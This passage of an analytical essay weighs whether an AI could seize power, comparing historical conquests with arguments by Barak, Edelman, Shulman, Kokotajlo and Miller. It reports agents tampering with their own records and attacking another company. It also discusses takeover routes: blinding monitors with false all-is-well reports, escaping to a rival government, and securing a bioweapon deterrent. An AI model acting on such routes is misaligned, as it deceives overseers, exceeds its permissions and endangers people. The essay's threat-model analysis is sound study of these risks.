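All three proposals assume that being good at thinking would make an AI good at gaining power, or at least that enough copies could make up the difference. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, engineering and many other short-term tasks, whose results people can judge as soon as the work is finished. But nobody can judge a strategy for running a country until years later.

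Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. A powerful computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but both do about equally badly a few weeks ahead. They think politics and business are similarly chaotic, so extra intelligence helps less the further ahead someone plans. They also point out that an AI with long-term goals would face humans who have short-term AI tools of their own. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a significant advantage over one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers.

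Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

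Commenters on the Alignment Forum attacked both parts of the argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. One wrote that chaos theory mostly concerns systems that stay within limits and eventually forget where they started. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries, so an early lead can keep growing. Another cited a study that used the same Swedish data and found that more able chief executives ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was not very large. Army tests are also weak evidence of charisma or military talent. A reader on Barak and Edelman's own site objected that an AI would need to find only one strategy that worked.

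The historical cases support Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term planning. Nobody who called the Estates-General was planning for Bonaparte, and Cortés could not have counted on Narváez to bring him a second army. But Cortés didn't need to see years ahead, because he repeatedly noticed opportunities and acted on them within days. Bribing an officer or breaking into a network is a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition, and they expect AI to be very good at those. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that depends on a ten-year plan than against one that takes opportunities as they arise.

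Some of Barak and Edelman's other claims look weaker than they did in 2022. They doubted that training by reward would work well for long tasks, because the useful signal fades as a task gets longer. Developers have since made this kind of training central to models that work on software for hours. They also thought that an AI trained on separate short tasks would not accept a bad result on one task to do better on later ones. The agents at OpenAI that gave up their own chances did something close to this, though to benefit other agents.

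One reply on the Alignment Forum has held up better. Its writer warned that developers who reward results will also reward AIs for covering up trouble and tampering with records, and guessed a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem. In the OpenAI incident, at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small. The writer was more worried that developers would train away only the tampering they noticed, and so favour AIs that planned further ahead and hid it better. Another participant expected businesses to deal with the problem once it began to cost them money.

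None of this refutes Barak and Edelman's main claim, because no AI has ever led a country or a large company for years. But their claim that people with AI tools could compete with an AI also requires the tools to keep working for those people, as OpenAI's agents were supposed to do.

### Chips, electricity and repairs

However well an AI planned, it would need people to keep its computers running. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. The chips also break. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures, mostly of hardware, interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days. Software restarted the training almost every time, but people had to replace the broken parts. People also run the power stations and repair the cables.

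A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI could do with power if it still needed people to do the work, and how that would differ from a chief executive imposing his values on everyone. Another replied that the AI would convince people it was safe, get them to build robots as fast as possible, and take over once the robots could do the work. Until then, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, and they could still reverse the takeover by refusing to work.

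Refusal to cooperate has defeated a seizure of power before. In March 1920 soldiers and nationalist politicians led by Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin, and the elected government fled. Workers across Germany went on strike, Berlin lost electricity and tram service, and officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days.

But rulers can depend on people for almost everything and still control them. The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru relied on local people for most of their food and labour for generations, and those people could rarely withhold it all at once. Berlin's workers knew there had been a coup, and their unions told them when to stop work, whereas technicians in a data centre might not know that anything had happened. In one reader's summary of the takeover that Cotra fears, people go on supplying the computing power and building better models throughout. Technicians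 would get their instructions from their usual managers, and replacing a chip for the AI would be no different from replacing one for the company.

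## From one country to the whole world: where the cases stop fitting

An AI that took over a company, or even a government, would still control only part of the world. Pizarro and Lenin never came close to controlling all of it either. Some of the reasons nobody has taken over the whole world would also hold back an AI, but others might not.

### The size of empires

A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2020 talk objected that if each conquest makes the next one easier, somebody should have conquered everything by now. Kokotajlo answered that nobody has ever owned all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. He thought empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive, the population speaks more languages, and groups lose cohesion when their enemies are weak and far away.

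Another participant observed that large premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people, give or take less than a factor of two. The figure comes from an informal blog post, *Computational Limits of Empire* (2017), which starts from the US census of 1880. That census took eight years to tabulate, and the government used a punched-card machine for the 1890 census, which counted 63 million people. Rome had also peaked at around 60 million, so the post asks whether earlier states couldn't process enough information to govern more people. The post describes its survey of empires as far from systematic, and the survey leaves out empires from 1700 onward.

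*What was the biggest state?* (2026) offers a broader check. It combines about 15,000 historical boundary maps with estimates of where people lived.

| State | Period | Estimated peak population |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 31 BCE–394 | 45 million |
| Han China | 202 BCE–237 | 51 million |
| Gupta Empire, India | 324–554 | 69 million |
| Mongol Empire | 1206–1293 | 120 million |
| Tughlaq dynasty, India | 1326–1414 | 100 million |
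| Ming China | 1375–1644 | 87 million |
| Mughal Empire, India | 1497–1858 | 180 million |
| Qing China | 1645–1911 | 430 million |

The limit fits the three oldest empires fairly well. It also fits the Mongols and the Tughlaqs, who exceeded it and soon began to lose territory. But the Mughals ruled more than 100 million people for about a century, and the economic historian Angus Maddison put Ming China at about 160 million in 1600, nearly twice the figure in the table. Qing China had passed 400 million by 1850, two decades before the telegraph reached it. So 60 million was not a general limit for governments that relied on horses and paper, and leaving out everything after 1700 removed the clearest counterexamples.

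The ancient figures are also very uncertain. One historian spent months hoping to estimate the Achaemenid Persian Empire's population to within a factor of two or three (*The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*). A popular figure is 49.4 million, while *What was the biggest state?* gives 17 million.

A simpler explanation for the apparent limit is that the ancient world had far fewer people. Two thousand years ago, up to half of humanity lived under Rome or the Han (Scheidel 2009, *Rome and China*). Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) report in *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* that from 3000 BCE to 1800, the most populous state's share of humanity grew in proportion to the square root of the world's population. If the world's population quadrupled, the top state's share doubled, so its own population grew eightfold. Taagepera and Nemčok can't explain this pattern,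 and it has since reversed. The Qing ruled about a third of humanity in 1800, whereas India, now the most populous state, has less than a fifth.

The telegraph and the aeroplane have existed for more than a century, and in that time the European empires have broken up, which counts against the idea that slow communication is what prevents a world empire. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel studied 20 empires and concluded that they stop growing about 14 days' travel from the capital. Persian couriers could cover the 1,600-mile road from Sardis to Susa in a week. On this account, Russia sold Alaska because it was too far away, and built the Trans-Siberian railway to get messengers to Vladivostok within 14 days. They think aircraft now make a global empire possible, perhaps within a couple more generations.

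Marchetti and Ausubel explain the rule by claiming that people must renew their submission to a chief once every lunar month, which is hard to take seriously. Spain also governed Mexico through viceroys for three centuries from a distance of two months or more, though Marchetti and Ausubel consider viceroys a weak and dangerous substitute. *The scale of empire* (Scheidel, 2021) instead links the size of empires to geography and ecology.

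Distance forces rulers to rely on deputies, who have ambitions of their own. Cortés was a deputy who mutinied, and the Mongol Empire split when members of the ruling family fought over the succession. An AI could send copies of itself to govern distant places and stay in constant touch with them. If the copies kept the same aims, the AI would avoid this problem, although copies with different information might still disagree.

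Governing unwilling people also takes a lot of resources. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten the United States with much older weapons. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that law, ethics and concern for their reputation limited what they could do to suppress an insurgency. An AI without those limits could watch people through billions of smartphones and detect a rebellion as soon as it began. That might make it feasible to hold the whole world. But Shulman was describing an AI to which governments had already surrendered, so his answer doesn't explain how it would reach that point.

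### Support from home

Cortés relied on ships for men and gunpowder, and the Aztecs could not attack the ports those ships sailed from. An AI's computers, by contrast, would be inside the countries it was trying to control. Shulman thinks an AI would be most vulnerable early on, because large server farms are easy to identify, and he expects it to stay hidden for as long as it can.

The closest equivalent to Spain might be a government that had fallen behind in AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman imagined an escaped AI approaching North Korea, Russia or China and offering to help it catch up with the United States. In return, the AI would ask for server farms, and for workers to build robots. It could prove its usefulness by handing over some technology at once, and warn that another government might accept the offer if this one refused. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid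 enough to agree. Shulman said one might hope none would, but thought an AI would have plenty of arguments.

Governments have taken large risks to hurt a rival. Louis XVI spent about a billion livres helping American rebels fight Britain, which added heavily to the debts that later brought down his own monarchy. But the rebels were an ocean away, while a government that sheltered an AI would have the danger in its own territory, although it would also control the power supply. Charles V had similar power over Cortés and used it to take Mexico away from him. An AI would therefore be safer with more than one host, or with a quick way to become independent of the first.

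An AI might not need many allies if it could make each one much stronger. Shulman pointed to the invasions of Iraq, where he thought American forces had destroyed roughly a hundred times what they lost in direct combat, largely because their weapons were accurate. Better software for finding targets could give an ally a similar advantage fairly quickly, without new factories.

The conquerors' home governments also gave them legal standing. Cortés's claim to act for the Spanish crown mattered mostly to other Spaniards, who might otherwise have treated him as a criminal. The East India Company collected Bengal's taxes in the name of the Mughal emperor. An AI has no sovereign to appeal to, but it could send instructions in the name of the company that runs it, or through an official who trusts it. This would work only while people believed the company or official was still in charge, so the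 AI would lose its standing if it openly claimed power.

### Defenders who know about the danger

The Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Spain, but AI takeover is the subject of books and government hearings, and developers test their systems for signs of it.

Shulman thinks training makes an AI conspiracy "astonishingly difficult" in one respect, because it keeps adjusting a system towards whatever its human evaluators rate highly. Plotting AIs would therefore have to produce good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion whenever asked. Training would also reward an AI for revealing the plot, and no human conspirators have faced these conditions.

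Even so, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He thinks people protect computers much worse than physical places. If AIs broke into the systems that train and monitor them, their makers would keep getting reports that all was well, and would no longer be able to fix the problem. A warning would also have to reach someone in time. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company.

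Japan shows that a warning can achieve little by itself. For two centuries its government, the shogunate, had let no Europeans trade there except the Dutch, at Nagasaki. Through them and Chinese merchants it learned that Britain had defeated China in 1842. The Dutch king wrote in 1844 to advise opening the country, and in 1852 the Dutch warned the shogunate about the American fleet. The officials who received the 1852 warning told few others and did little about it.

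Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships that Japan could not match. He came back with a larger fleet early the next year, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports. Treaties signed in 1858 limited Japan's import duties and put foreigners outside the authority of its courts.

Most of the adaptation came later, much of it from the shogunate's opponents. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, clashed with foreigners in the early 1860s, and Western fleets shelled both of them. The domains responded by buying Western ships and rifles, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. The new government abolished the domains, introduced conscription and hired foreign experts. Many of its leaders spent nearly two years touring America and Europe to study how things worked there. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 but did not regain full control of its import duties until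 1911.

So the government that received the warning fell, and the country survived under a different one. Japan had fifteen years between Perry's arrival and the new regime, and it could buy the same kinds of weapons it faced. The Americans also wanted ports and trade more than territory, and were soon busy with a civil war. Japan is good evidence that a society can catch up if its first encounter with a stronger power doesn't destroy it. People facing an AI might have far less than fifteen years, and they would need AI systems that still worked for them. A failed early takeover attempt could help them as Perry's visit helped Japan, by making the danger impossible to ignore.

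### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them could still destroy the victor's cities after losing a war. Atahualpa could do nothing to Spain after his capture. Open conquest of the whole world is therefore far more dangerous than anything Cortés attempted.

A defender needs only a few weapons to survive the first attack. Suppose it has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. The chance of destroying all ten is

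0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

To be 90% sure of destroying all ten submarines, the attacker would need about a 99% chance against each. But the chances may not be independent, because a new way of finding one submarine would probably help find the rest. Shulman suggests that AI could get much better at interpreting sensor data and so locate hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles. An AI's human allies might then disarm a nuclear power before it could respond.

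Nuclear weapons are less effective against an AI that gains control from within, because deterrence requires someone to notice the attack and have something to threaten. In one of Shulman's scenarios, rival countries rush to build automated factories and armies, each afraid of falling behind, and the AIs that help build them corrupt the software. A government has no attack to retaliate against until its army disobeys an order, and by then the most obvious targets are in its own country.

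The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in August 1991, when officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut him off from the equipment he would have used to authorise a launch. The arsenal didn't help him or stop the country from breaking up that December. But an AI that captured one nuclear state from within would still have to deal with eight others. It would have to capture those too, or keep them from realising what had happened.

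Shulman also doubts that the threat of destruction would deter an AI as much as it deters people. Developers create and delete copies of a system all the time during training, so an AI might care little about the survival of any one copy. It could accept a nuclear war if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild, though Shulman admits that rebuilding industry from a few sites would take either an enormous amount of equipment or technology much more advanced than today's. Human conquerors have also usually wanted living subjects, and Patel noted that much of a colony's value lay in its people. An AI with robots might not have that reason for restraint.

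He also suggests that an AI could acquire a deterrent, a biological weapon capable of killing most people. Governments might then hesitate to bomb its data centres. Patel thought they might accept terrible losses rather than let the AI take over, but Shulman answered that leaders facing certain death now might gamble on its promises instead. An AI could well take over this way, but it would need exotic military technology, because a weapon that can kill most of humanity is far beyond any now in use.

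### Would rival AIs protect people?

Several companies and countries are building advanced AI, so one AI's attempt to seize power might threaten the other AIs. On the balance-of-power view, they would join forces to stop it, as European states did against Napoleon. People could then live safely among AIs that were each too weak to dominate the rest.

The history of colonialism is a reason to doubt this. Spain and Portugal were rivals, but in 1494 they agreed on a line dividing the lands they expected to find outside Europe. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African rulers present. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. When the Boxer rebels besieged the foreign embassies in Beijing in 1900, eight powers sent troops together, including Russia and Japan, which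 were at war with each other four years later. One online commenter imagines a Native American who makes the disastrous mistake of expecting the European balance of power to protect his people as long as they sign treaties like everyone else.

But rivalry did protect some people for a while. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, bargained with both Britain and France for about sixty years after 1701. They lost much of that leverage in 1763, when France gave up its claims in the region. Siam, now Thailand, lost a lot of territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies in Burma and Indochina. Both peoples were useful to two rivals that could not agree to divide them. People might be useful to competing AIs in the same way, until the AIs reached an agreement or no longer needed human help.

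Unlike European empires, AIs are built by people who can instruct them to report on one another. Shulman warned that this fails if all the AIs want to take over, because the one meant to raise the alarm would join in. Many of the apparent rivals might also be copies of the same few models. But he thought AI factions that were bad at coordinating might deter one another, since any two that fought would both lose ground to the rest.

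The economist James Miller has argued that competition could push an AI to act too early. Cortés could have waited for Spanish power in the Americas to grow, but another conquistador might then have taken Mexico. Similarly, an AI that expected stronger rivals might try to seize poorly defended data centres before they did, even if this started a war with humans and the AI could lose it.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it acts today and a 60% chance if it can still act in a year. It has only a 25% chance of lasting the year without a rival winning or someone replacing it. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% chance of success, so it does better to act now. It should wait only if its chance of lasting the year is above a third.

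Miller takes some comfort from this, because people might defeat the first AIs that tried. Competition could also make an AI keep its promises to its human allies, since other people it hoped to recruit would be watching. But he notes that an AI unsure of winning would have more reason to use terror than one that could win easily. Early attempts could therefore do a lot of damage, even if they failed and left people better prepared.

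### How large a lead is enough?

Rivals can't check an AI that has pulled far enough ahead of them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the necessary lead might be short. He borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

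which is about 91% for a lead of 400 points. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He thought the strongest state had been able to beat the whole world of thirty years earlier on several occasions in the past three centuries.

Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI or AI project would get far enough ahead to take over if it chose to.

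One commenter doubted the German example, arguing that German tanks sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel because the world of that time could not have supplied an army built for 1939. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used the region's industry. The same commenter mentioned Afghanistan, where the Americans failed politically even though their opponents' weapons mostly dated from before 1990. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

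Another objection is that Germany was already a large part of the world economy. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. A better comparison might be a single company sent back thirty years, with excellent products but no army. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide, since Cortés also began with a tiny fraction of Mexico's. That is true, but if Cortés had a thirty-year lead, it was in the weapons he carried.

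Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get ahead when the rest of the world produces more ideas. In his model, everyone can use published ideas, but each project keeps some of its own secret. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, while the leader keeps 10 of its own secret and its closest rival keeps 9. After three years the leader can use 330 ideas and its rival 327. The leader gets ahead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world, but its lead is less than 1%. For the lead to become decisive, each idea would have to help a project find more, so that a small difference grew quickly.

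Christiano answered that a project which kept its technology to itself would give up income, while competitors that sold theirs would buy more computing power and overtake it. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies can run for years on investors' money, but a commenter noted that investors' wealth would soon be small relative to an economy growing that fast. Another commenter suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo doubted that sales alone could bring anyone to power, because a company that successful would attract taxes, imitators or nationalisation.

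Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, and he recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the year's best. One reviewer disagreed, saying that the correction changed the conclusion significantly but left the core claim intact. Christiano had accepted part of that claim from the beginning, agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and would do so sooner if technology advanced faster. A government can tax a booming economy to fund a secret project, so the project doesn't have to sell anything to keep up. An AI inside such a project would have a state's money and protection as long as the government trusted it, so it wouldn't need to look for a host abroad.
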